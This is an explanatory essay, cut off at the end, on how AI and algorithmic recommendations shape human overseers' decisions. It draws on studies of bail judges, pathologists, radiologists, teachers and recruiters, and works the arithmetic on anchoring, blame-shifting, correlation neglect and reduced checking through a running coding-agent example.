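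On June 8, 2011, a new state law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low-risk or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a short reason such as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90% of cases fell below the cutoff of 14 points, but judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. A cutoff of around 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. The same predictions could have supported a much stricter recommendation, so the choice of cutoff was political.

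Albright analyzed about 131,000 cases in two ways. One compares how judges' treatment of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the group with the recommendation, changed in June 2011 with how their treatment of high-risk defendants changed. Anything else that made judges more lenient that month should have affected both groups. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation, an increase of about half from a starting level of 31%.

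The other method uses only cases near the cutoff. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are much alike, but after the law only those with 13 came with a recommendation to release. At the cutoff, the release rate jumped by 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation didn't cause all of that jump, because a defendant with 13 points also carried the label "moderate" instead of "high", and was less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier jump leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff were released without money bail, so this is a rise of nearly 40%.

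Another complication is that the law required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which they could leave out of the conversation before. Some judges may therefore have been responding to predictions they had previously ignored.

Albright estimated how often this happened from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing it changed the release rate by 7.9 points before the law and by 9.9 points after it. If judges react to the label in the same way whenever they hear it, they must have been using it in about 7.9/9.9, or 80%, of cases before the law. The estimate near the upper cutoff then contains the recommendation's effect plus 20% of the effect of the label there:

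6.2 = R + 0.20 × L

Albright's estimates imply that hearing "moderate" instead of "high" had an effect of between 0 and 8.1 percentage points, which puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points. This gives the paper's main result, that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for cases near the cutoff.

The 80% figure is rough because less than three months of data come from before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 could be due to chance. But Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge needs little help from a checklist to see that they are low-risk, yet their release rate still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

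### Why blame is a plausible explanation

If a recommendation only passed on a prediction, judges who already knew the prediction should have ignored it. Albright's alternative is that it changed what a mistake would cost them. In this model, a judge requires money bail when

P(jail) × C(jail) < P(misconduct) × C(misconduct)

The left side is the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, times the harm to the judge if that happens. The right side is the chance that a defendant released without money bail skips court or commits a crime, times the harm to the judge from the resulting outcry. The harms are unequal because people can see when a release was a mistake, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would not have committed a crime.

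Suppose, with invented numbers, that money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3, and release has a 20% chance of leading to misconduct, which the judge counts as a loss of 10. The expected loss is 1.5 for money bail and 2 for release, so the judge requires money bail. If the legislature then recommends release, the loss from misconduct drops to 7 because the judge can say that the law advised release. The expected loss from release falls to 1.4, and the judge releases the defendant without having learned anything new about them.

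In *Who decides*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, McKay (2025) quotes Albright as saying that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". In the paper's anecdotes, New York judges told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, while a school therapist wondered how anyone could let a patient go after an algorithm had rated the patient high-risk.

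Still, Albright didn't measure blame. The study shows that something other than the prediction changed the judges' decisions, and blame is one possible explanation. Judges may also have taken the law as a statement of how the public weighs jail against the risk of crime, which would be implied advice of the kind that McKenzie and colleagues describe. Effort may have played a small part too, since requiring money now took a few extra words. In the Minneapolis Fed's version of the abstract, Albright writes more broadly that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which could include all three.

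*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) gives the blame account some support. It found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. The judges presumably didn't get worse at judging risk before the vote, but they had more to lose from a visible mistake. However, detention also looks tougher than release, so they might have detained more defendants even without a recommendation.

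The same arithmetic applies to an escalation. In the running example, a wrong deletion is three times as harmful as a needless archiving, and the independent reviewer disagrees with 35 of 100 recommendations to delete. Following the recommendation in those 35 cases causes 45 units of harm and overriding it causes 20, so a reviewer who bears the full harm of either choice should override.

Suppose instead that an employer holds the reviewer fully responsible for a bad override but lets "the system recommended it" excuse 60% of the harm from a bad approval. The reviewer is now held responsible for a harm of 18 when following the recommendation and 20 when overriding it. The reviewer therefore approves all 35 deletions despite having looked at each case and reached a different view, so asking them to look harder won't help.

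How much this matters depends on whether the overseer answers to someone else. The owner of a small shop has no manager to satisfy and loses the records whether or not the agent recommended deleting them, though following advice may soften the regret. An employee who approves refunds or deletions for a large company is more like the judge. An agent's recommendation is a weaker excuse than a state law, though, unless the company treats it as policy.

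### What an override is worth

If recommendations suppress disagreement, the loss depends on how good that disagreement would have been. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured this for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode an algorithm's advice to release or detain in 18% of cases overall, and in 54% of the cases where it advised detention.

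Those overrides are hard to evaluate because a judge may just want to release more people, which is a difference in values and not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85% it rated lowest-risk.

No one can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Judges received cases more or less at random within a given shift, which helped Angelova and colleagues estimate this. They plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the line to a judge who releases everyone. They repeated this for defendants below different risk-score cutoffs to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have achieved at each release rate.

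An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Releasing every defendant would have led to a misconduct rate of about 14.7%, below the 15.9% among the defendants the judges released.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They differed from their colleagues in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. They overrode it about as often, and treated the information it did have in much the same way. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after another defendant on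 pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

A reviewer's objection can be useful evidence even when it shouldn't overrule the system. Angelova and colleagues find that fully automating bail decisions would beat the average judge, which could be a reason to take away most people's power to override. But the independent reviewer in the running example is right in 43% of disagreements. A reviewer who tossed a coin would be right in 20%, because the system is wrong 20% of the time however the coin lands, so those objections would carry no information. An objection from the independent reviewer more than doubles the probability that the system is wrong, which could justify a second look before a deletion, if not an automatic veto.

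The effect of a recommendation also depends on which objections it suppresses. In the example so far, the reviewer has been equally reliable on every question. Suppose instead that on 40 of the 100 questions the reviewer knows something relevant, like the tax audit, and is right 95% of the time. On the other 60, the reviewer is mostly guessing and is right about 62% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 75%.

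| What the reviewer does | Objections | Correct objections | Accuracy of final answers | Independent information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers independently | 35 | 15 | 75% | 0.123 bits |
| Defers only when mostly guessing | 9.2 | 7.6 | 86% | 0.138 bits |
| Defers on every question | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 bits |

A reviewer who defers only when guessing does better than either the system or the reviewer working alone. Their answers carry slightly more information than fully independent ones, because an objection also shows that the reviewer was confident. If a label discouraged only weak objections, it would help the operator, at least when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But the reviewer would still withhold half of the correct objections, which could be too many if a single wrong deletion would be a disaster.

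Implied advice might have less influence on people with a strong reason to disagree, since they need advice less. The effort of explaining an override and the wish to avoid blame don't weaken in the same way. The tax audit may take a paragraph to explain, and the owner may be quite sure about it and still prefer not to be the one who overruled the system. The bail judges also suggest that confidence can be misplaced, because the weaker ones overrode the algorithm about as often as the better ones, apparently without knowing that their reasons were poor.

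An operator can learn from experience whose objections to trust. The judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well. But the operator needs a record of each reviewer's objections, and a reviewer who copies 90% of the recommendations needs ten times as many questions to build one as a reviewer who copies none.

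## How a suggested answer pulls the overseer's own estimate

The bail judges may have acted against their own view of a case because the law protected them from blame. A suggested answer can also change the view itself, as when the shop's owner lowered the downtime estimate from 30 minutes to 20 because the agent had suggested ten. This can happen even when the owner has no reason to fear blame and doesn't notice the shift.

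### The wheel experiment

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They spun it in front of participants, asked whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then asked for an estimate of the actual percentage. Collins (2025) reports in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that people who saw 10 estimated 25% and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The 20-point difference between the estimates was about 36% of the 55-point difference between the numbers on the wheel.

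A number from a spinning wheel gives people no good reason to change their estimate. Collins contrasts this with asking whether Elvis was older or younger than 75 when he died, where people might reasonably suppose that the questioner picked 75 for a reason. A coding agent's number is much more like the 75, because the agent usually has some basis for it.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number they have seen and adjust away from it, but not far enough. According to later work described in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), adjusting takes effort, and people tend to stop once they reach an estimate that seems plausible. If the shop's owner thinks that anything from 15 to 45 minutes is plausible, the owner will stop at about 15 after a suggestion of ten minutes, and at about 45 after a suggestion of an hour.

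A competing explanation is that the suggestion changes which facts come to mind. An owner considering whether ten minutes is right may remember the last update, which went quickly, but not the one before, which took all night. The owner may weigh the remembered evidence well, but that evidence is one-sided.

Stopping early may also be sensible for a busy owner if another half hour of thought would improve the estimate by only a minute or two. Rastogi and colleagues call this a rational trade-off between accuracy and time.

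The accounts imply different remedies. More time should help an owner who stopped adjusting too early. It may do little for an owner who keeps remembering facts that fit the suggestion. That owner would probably gain more from looking for a reason the suggestion could be wrong. An owner who stopped because accuracy wasn't worth the effort will use extra time only if a mistake would have serious consequences.

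### Pathologists and an AI's cell counts

*Stuck on Suggestions* measured this pull in an experiment with pathology experts. The 28 participants, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate. The weights given earlier, 0.55 on the expert's own estimate and 0.44 on the AI's, describe these second answers.

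In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, which modestly increased the pull of the AI's estimate. With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the same advice can still do harm when a decision depends on a cutoff, as pathologists' decisions often do. One kind of DNA test, for example, requires a sample with 25% tumor cells. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert crossed to the AI's side of that cutoff. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

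The weight of 0.44 is an average, so different behaviors could produce it. The experts might have moved 44% of the way toward the AI's answer on every image, or copied its answer on 44% of the images and ignored it on the rest.

The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They were therefore far from following the AI blindly, but bad advice still moved them.

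That comparison probably makes the experts look more discerning than they were. Cases in which the AI was closer include many in which the expert's first estimate was unusually bad. An expert who looks again at such an image will tend to do better even without help, and the improvement would look like a move toward the AI. The experiment had no second round without the AI, so the size of this effect is unknown. The AI's display also marked the cells it had detected and gave examples to explain its reasoning, so the experts may have been responding to that evidence as well as to its estimate.

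### Giving people more time

Rastogi and colleagues tried to reduce anchoring by giving people more time. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to predict whether students would pass a class. The workers saw facts about each student along with an AI's prediction, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to answer. The researchers reversed some of the AI's predictions to test whether workers could overcome a bad anchor. Workers given 25 seconds disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than those given less.

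Collins doubts that this result shows much. It barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. He also points out that workers may defer to the AI unless they find a clear reason not to. Those who disagreed with it may have used the extra seconds to find such a reason, rather than to adjust away from an anchor.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave workers more time on the cases where the AI had low confidence. The extra time helped them resist wrong predictions if the display also showed that the AI's confidence was low. But overall accuracy was about the same however the time was allocated because, as Collins notes, whatever made workers less likely to follow a wrong prediction also made them less likely to follow a right one.

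### Whether following advice is a bias

Collins mainly objects to the word "bias". The researchers had told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and had chosen practice examples that matched that figure. In the first experiment's test, the AI was only 58% accurate, partly because of the reversed predictions. Workers who believed what they had been told and shown would follow the AI and do badly on the reversed cases. Collins thinks it wasn't irrational for them to act on the information they had, even though it turned out to be wrong.

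Some simple mathematics supports him. Suppose the owner's estimate and the agent's have independent errors, with average squared errors of s² and a². If the owner gives the agent's number a weight of w, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

(1 − w)²s² + w²a²

which is smallest when w = s² / (s² + a²). If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and it cuts the average squared error in half. If the agent's typical error is half the owner's, the best weight is 0.8. By this standard the pathologists' 0.44 looks about right, since the AI was closer to the truth than the expert in 297 of the 531 cases where one of them was closer.

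Collins thinks that people usually move too little toward the suggested answer. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. He also reanalyzed data from an experiment in which people could adjust an algorithm's forecasts. One group's adjustments increased the error, and another's made no difference.

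Research with bare recommendations also supports him. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. The participants then saw an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. If any probability above 50% is counted as a "yes", their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%. Adopting every recommendation would have raised it to 76.3%.

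How much participants changed their estimates depended on what they already believed. Those who were at least 90% sure hardly changed their estimates when the AI's recommendation matched their view, but changed them by 20 to 29 percentage points when it didn't. Participants who leaned only slightly against the recommendation changed theirs by about 8 points.

Probability theory would suggest almost the reverse. The AI recommended "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who weren't. Someone who starts at 45% and treats that recommendation as independent evidence should move up to about 69%, while someone who starts at 2.5% should move up only to about 7%. So participants seem to have moved too little when unsure and too far when sure. The large moves may still have been wise, because people who are right 62% of the time probably shouldn't be nearly certain so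 often.

Telling participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they revised their answers. An operator who publishes a success rate may therefore not get reviewers to give recommendations the right weight.

A small shift can also reverse a yes-or-no answer. If an owner thinks there is a 55% chance that someone will need the old orders, and the agent's "Delete (Recommended)" lowers that estimate by 8 points to 47%, the owner might now delete the accounts. The shift may be reasonable, but the operator sees only a "yes" and can't tell that the owner was leaning the other way. Collins's objection is therefore a good answer to the charge that people are irrational, but it leaves open how much an operator can learn from their answers.

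### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

People can give advice too little weight and still use it badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI gave probabilities, such as a 30% chance of a particular abnormality, but didn't recommend a diagnosis. Five experienced chest specialists also assessed every patient, and the study treated their average opinion as the correct answer.

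The AI was more accurate by this standard than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. It rose when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. They wrote each aided judgment as a sum of two pieces of evidence, measured in log-odds:

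aided judgment = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own judgment)

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 if the first term counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own judgment. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. These figures aren't on the same scale as the pathologists' 0.44, which is a weight in an average of two percentages.

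In the running example, the system is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 75%, so when they disagree the odds are 4 to 3 in favor of the system. A reviewer with the radiologists' weights would turn the system's odds of 4 into 4^0.26 = 1.43 and their own odds of 3 into 3^0.88 = 2.63. They would feel about 65% sure of their own answer, which is right only 43% of the time when the two disagree. If they were equally confident on every question, they would override the system in all 35 disagreements. Their answers would keep the full 0.123 bits of independent information, but their accuracy would stay at 75%.

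Underweighting alone can't explain why some judgments got worse, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still improves. The best-fitting model therefore included a second mistake, called correlation neglect, in which the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

An AI's suggested estimate can mislead the overseer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist estimates a 40% chance of it from the X-ray, and the AI estimates 30%. Compared with the 10% base rate, the AI's figure looks like evidence for the abnormality. If the radiologist adds that evidence to their own judgment at a quarter of its apparent strength, their estimate rises from 40% to about 48%. But they have already counted the shadow that raised the AI's estimate. Once they account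 for this overlap, the AI's lower figure may well be a reason to go below 40%.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by what correlation neglect would do in each.

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of cases | Observed change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

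The error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict. It averaged 0.22 across the whole experiment. The three changes, weighted by their shares, almost exactly cancel, so the average effect of the AI was close to zero.

Seeing the patient's history, which the AI never used, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%. An ideal reasoner could have combined the radiologists' judgments with the AI's predictions and done better than either.

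### When advice makes decisions worse

Amin and colleagues use a Bayesian model to work out when correlation neglect makes a person do worse with advice than without it. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number from many small clues, some of which they share. The overlap, λ, is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person also has. The precision of an estimate, τ, measures how much information it contains and is higher when its errors are smaller.

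Write τ₀ for the precision of the background knowledge that anyone would start with, τ_H for the person's own information and τ_A for the AI's. A person working alone has an average squared error of 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H). If the person adds the AI's estimate as though it were independent, the error becomes

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the person would have if none of the clues overlapped, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the two errors shows that when λ is below one half, even a weak AI helps. When λ is above one half, the AI makes the person worse unless

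τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

Suppose the owner and the coding agent both estimate the downtime from the server's logs, and the owner has already used 70% of the agent's clues. If τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the agent's estimate must reach a precision of 0.8 before it helps the owner.

| Agent's precision | Owner alone | Agent alone | Owner who double-counts | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
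| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better. With a weak agent, the owner does best by ignoring the suggestion. With an agent about as good as the owner, the two do better together than either does alone, even though the owner double-counts. With a stronger agent, the owner does better by adopting the agent's number. An ideal reasoner would gain from the agent's estimate in every row.

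Amin and colleagues argue that better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, because when a new model finds more clues in the same pool of data, the share that the person already knows stays about the same. Overlap should therefore depend mostly on the kind of question. A programmer who reviews a change by reading the same files as the agent probably overlaps with it a lot. The shop's owner, who knows about the tax audit and has never read the code, probably has little overlap and is less exposed to this problem.

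The model assumes that people give the AI's estimate its full apparent weight, which the radiologists didn't. In the first row of the table, an owner who double-counts but gives the agent's number only 26% of that weight has an error of 0.491, which is lower than when working alone. So caution toward advice can partly make up for misjudging how independent it is. This caution didn't produce an average gain for the radiologists, whose evidence was more complicated than the model's. But an operator should still be careful about urging reviewers to trust a system more, because more trust could make their decisions worse if the reviewers don't realize how much evidence they share with the system.

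### Whether the source matters

The effects described so far come from the content of the suggestion. People may also react to where they think it came from. Researchers can test this by showing people the same advice and changing only the stated source.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) studied more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because the work deserved an 8 in some cases and a 2 in the others. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from an AI and others that it came from a human colleague, then asked them all for a final grade.

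Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that when the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI gave final grades 22% further from the correct one than teachers who didn't. When the suggested grade was too lenient, that belief made no clear difference. Both groups saw the same number, a 5, so ordinary anchoring on it can't explain the gap.

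The teachers generally rated AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most didn't want to use it. But those shown a harsh grade tended to credit the AI with ability and responsibility, and these ratings statistically accounted for more than half of the effect. The researchers suggest that the harshness itself made the AI seem rigorous. That is plausible, but the study didn't randomize these ratings, so some teachers may have accepted the grade first and thought better of the AI afterward.

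In an escalation, then, how much reviewers say they trust a system is a poor guide to how closely they will check it. If strict advice seems more competent, they may also be slower to correct an agent that wrongly blocks a payment than one that wrongly lets it through. But the experiment used a single grading task with a checklist that made the right grade easy to work out, so the effect could be larger or smaller where the answer is less clear.

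Comparisons across experiments also suggest that people may give more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from other people. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a typical weight of about 0.30 for advice in general and about 0.45 for advice from an algorithm. These averages are weaker evidence than the teachers' experiment because they come from different tasks, and the algorithms' advice may have deserved more weight.

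### Suggested preferences

A suggestion can also pull someone's answer to a question that has no correct answer. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues studied the recommender systems that online stores and streaming services use, and found that people's own ratings shifted toward the ratings a system displayed. The same could happen if the coding agent asked the shop's owner to rate the importance of keeping a complete order history from 1 to 10 and suggested a 3.

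Suppose the owner would have said 8 without the suggestion of 3, and gives the suggestion a weight of 0.4. The owner then answers 6. If the agent learns from this and suggests 6 the next time, the owner answers 7.2, and later answers move closer to 8. The distortion corrects itself if the owner's preference doesn't change. But if seeing the 3 makes the owner care less about the order history, the owner's own estimate is no longer 8, and the agent has helped create the preference it was trying to learn.

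The only standard here is what the owner wants, so separating good advice from bad doesn't help. An operator can still measure the pull of a suggestion using the method of the wheel experiment. If the agent would consider any number from 3 to 6 reasonable, it can suggest one at random to each user, and the operator can see how much the users' answers change with it.

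## How a recommendation changes how hard the overseer looks

A recommendation can pull the owner's own estimate toward it, and it can also stop the owner from looking at the evidence at all. Suppose 40 of the 1,200 inactive accounts still hold store credit, and the owner would find this out by opening the order history. An owner who sees "Delete (Recommended)" may not open the history. This is effort crowding-out, the drop in a person's own searching or checking when advice is available.

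A recommendation is often meant to save that effort, so less checking isn't bad in itself. But the person doing the checking decides how much is worthwhile, and other people may need more.

### Advice first, then a search that costs something

In the model by Chen and colleagues, a person starts with a belief about how likely each possible state of the world is, and updates it correctly when advice arrives. The person then decides how much more to find out, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty the search is expected to remove. Finally, the person acts and receives a payoff.

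The person chooses the search with the highest payoff after subtracting the effort it takes. Chen and colleagues judge the decision by the payoff alone, because the effort often falls on the person privately and others can't easily observe it. For example, a patient cares whether the treatment was right, not how long the doctor spent reading the file.

For a yes/no question with even odds and equal stakes, their formulas imply a simple rule, which is to search until reaching a confidence of p and then stop, where

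p / (1 − p) = e^(w/λ)

Here w is the value of a right answer and λ is the effort needed to remove one unit of uncertainty (about 1.44 bits). The reviewer in the running example, who is right 75% of the time when working alone, fits this rule if w/λ is about 1.1.

If this reviewer sees a recommendation that is right 70% of the time, they start out 70% sure and search only enough to reach 75%. If the recommendation is right 80% of the time, they are already past the stopping point and don't search.

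| How often the recommendation is right | Reviewer's final accuracy | Recommendations overridden | Independent information if shown | Independent information if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 30% | 0.160 bits | 0.182 bits |
| 70% | 75% | 10% | 0.070 bits | 0.160 bits |
| 80% | 80% | 0% | 0 bits | 0.123 bits |

The recommendation never makes the reviewer less accurate, which is consistent with the two-state proof by Chen and colleagues. But the reviewer's answers carry less independent information in every row, and in the last row the reviewer catches none of the system's mistakes, even though their decisions have improved.

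The same rule suggests that making checking easier would help. If checking took half the effort, the reviewer would keep going until 90% sure, and so would no longer stop at a recommendation that is right 80% of the time. The answers would then carry 0.253 bits of information even with the recommendation on the screen. In the shop, a link that opens the relevant orders might improve the owner's judgment more than a warning to be careful.

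### Correct advice that makes treatment worse

In the three-state example by Chen and colleagues, a doctor makes worse treatment decisions with advice that is never wrong than with no advice. Not treating a patient always has a payoff of zero.

| Patient | Share of patients | Payoff from treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by the treatment | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
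| Severely ill | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |

Without AI, the doctor runs some imperfect tests, which let the doctor treat most of the severely ill patients and almost none of those whom the treatment would harm. The average payoff per patient is 0.364, or 0.120 after subtracting the 0.244 cost of the tests.

Now an AI flags every severely ill patient and nobody else. The doctor treats the flagged patients without testing them. Of the rest, a third are at low risk and treatment would harm the other two thirds, so treating them all would do more harm than good. Perfect tests would let the doctor treat only the low-risk patients, for an average gain of 0.33, but they would cost 0.64. Cheaper, partial tests aren't worth their cost either. The doctor therefore stops testing and treats none of the unflagged patients.

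The average payoff falls 17.6% to 0.300. The AI adds 0.043 by finding severely ill patients the doctor would have missed and 0.026 by preventing harmful treatments, but losses among low-risk patients subtract 0.133. Tests used to be worth doing because they could find severe illness, and they also identified low-risk patients. If the doctor had kept treating unflagged patients as before, the payoff would have risen to about 0.407, so the AI's information was useful and the overall loss came entirely from the doctor's response to it.

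The doctor has no reason to complain, because their payoff after costs has risen from 0.120 to 0.300. Chen and colleagues prove that under this kind of search cost, advice never lowers the person's own payoff after costs. An operator who relies on reviewers to report when a recommendation is hurting their work may therefore receive no reports.

Improving the advice can also make decisions worse. Chen and colleagues show that when harmful advice of this kind is possible, decision quality can first fall and then rise as the advice becomes more informative. Making advice easier to interpret can also lower decision quality, because advice that people don't understand doesn't discourage them from checking.

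They also give an example in which the person keeps checking but checks the wrong things. A worker sorts cases into three high-stakes categories and a routine one. Advice that a case is probably routine shifts some of the worker's attention to the routine category and away from the distinctions that matter more. The loss in this example is only about 0.6%, so harm that is possible in theory may not matter in practice. They prove that when a right answer is worth the same in every category, advice never lowers the average quality of this kind of sorting, however many categories there are.

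### When checking costs the same however sure you are

The reassuring result for two states depends on the model's assumption that someone who is already nearly certain needs little effort to become fully certain. But opening the order history takes the shop's owner the same five minutes whether they are 60% or 95% sure that nobody needs the accounts.

In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a job candidate and can either follow it or spend a fixed amount of effort to learn the right answer. The recruiter makes that effort only if the assessment leaves enough doubt.

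Suppose, in a simplified version, that the owner faces a yes/no question with even odds, where a right answer scores 1 and opening the order history subtracts 0.1. Without a recommendation, the owner always checks and is always right. A recommendation that is right 80% of the time doesn't change this, because checking scores 0.9 and following the recommendation scores only 0.8 on average. If the recommendation is right 95% of the time, following it scores 0.95 on average, so the owner stops checking and is wrong on 5% of questions. The owner therefore makes better decisions with the 80% agent than with the 95% agent, even though there are only two states.

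Dell'Acqua's general result is that accuracy is highest when the AI is either useless or perfect, and lower in between. As he acknowledges, this assumes that checking always reveals the truth. If the owner could still be wrong after opening the order history, a good enough agent would be more accurate than the owner's own check.

Both models also assume that people know how reliable the advice is. An owner who overrates the agent will stop checking too soon, even on questions where an ideal reasoner would benefit from the advice. An owner who underrates it will check more, and in Dell'Acqua's model this distrust can only improve decisions. In practice, distrust can also waste time and lead the owner to reject good advice.

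### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell’Acqua tested his theory in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through an online platform at their usual hourly rates. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview, based only on the candidates’ mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested this ability, so Dell’Acqua knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

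He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The instructions described how accurate each AI was. Recruiters practiced on 12 applications with feedback. The main analysis used the other 32 applications and left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI support | Time per application | Decisions that were right |
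|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Perfect | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the worse AI took about ten seconds longer per application than those with no AI. This is the strongest result in the experiment, but it doesn't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, and the one-second difference could easily be due to chance. The worse AI seems to have made people work harder, but the better one didn't measurably make them work less.

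Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application. Those without AI averaged about eight clicks, and the number didn't differ clearly between any of the groups. So the group with the worse AI apparently opened about as much information as the others but spent longer thinking about it, or about whether to believe the AI.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference between recruiters with the better AI and those with the worse AI could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were, those with the worse AI did better by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

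Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy difference would appear again if the experiment were repeated, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentages. The better AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as having performed "well" and made "some". Those words might have affected the recruiters more than the numbers did.

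His main objection is that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, compared with 74% for the recruiters who used it. By that standard, they relied on it too little. An ideal reasoner who is right 72% of the time alone would have followed the better AI almost always, but these recruiters followed it in only about 74% of cases. Even those with the perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although they had been told it was more than 99% accurate.

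Real people may therefore cut back on checking less than the theory predicts, and an experiment on fact-checking also found only a small crowding-out effect. This is good for operators who want independent answers but bad for those who want only accuracy.

### Being asked first

People may also check less because of what happened before they saw the recommendation. A coding agent often asks a few questions about what the user wants and then proposes a plan. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether those questions change how carefully people review the plan.

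They asked 180 people to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds, choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Each person saw three of six scenarios. Half the participants answered two clarifying questions before the assistant made its recommendation, and the other half received it straight away. Each scenario stated three requirements for the recommendation. Of the three recommendations each participant saw, two each broke one requirement.

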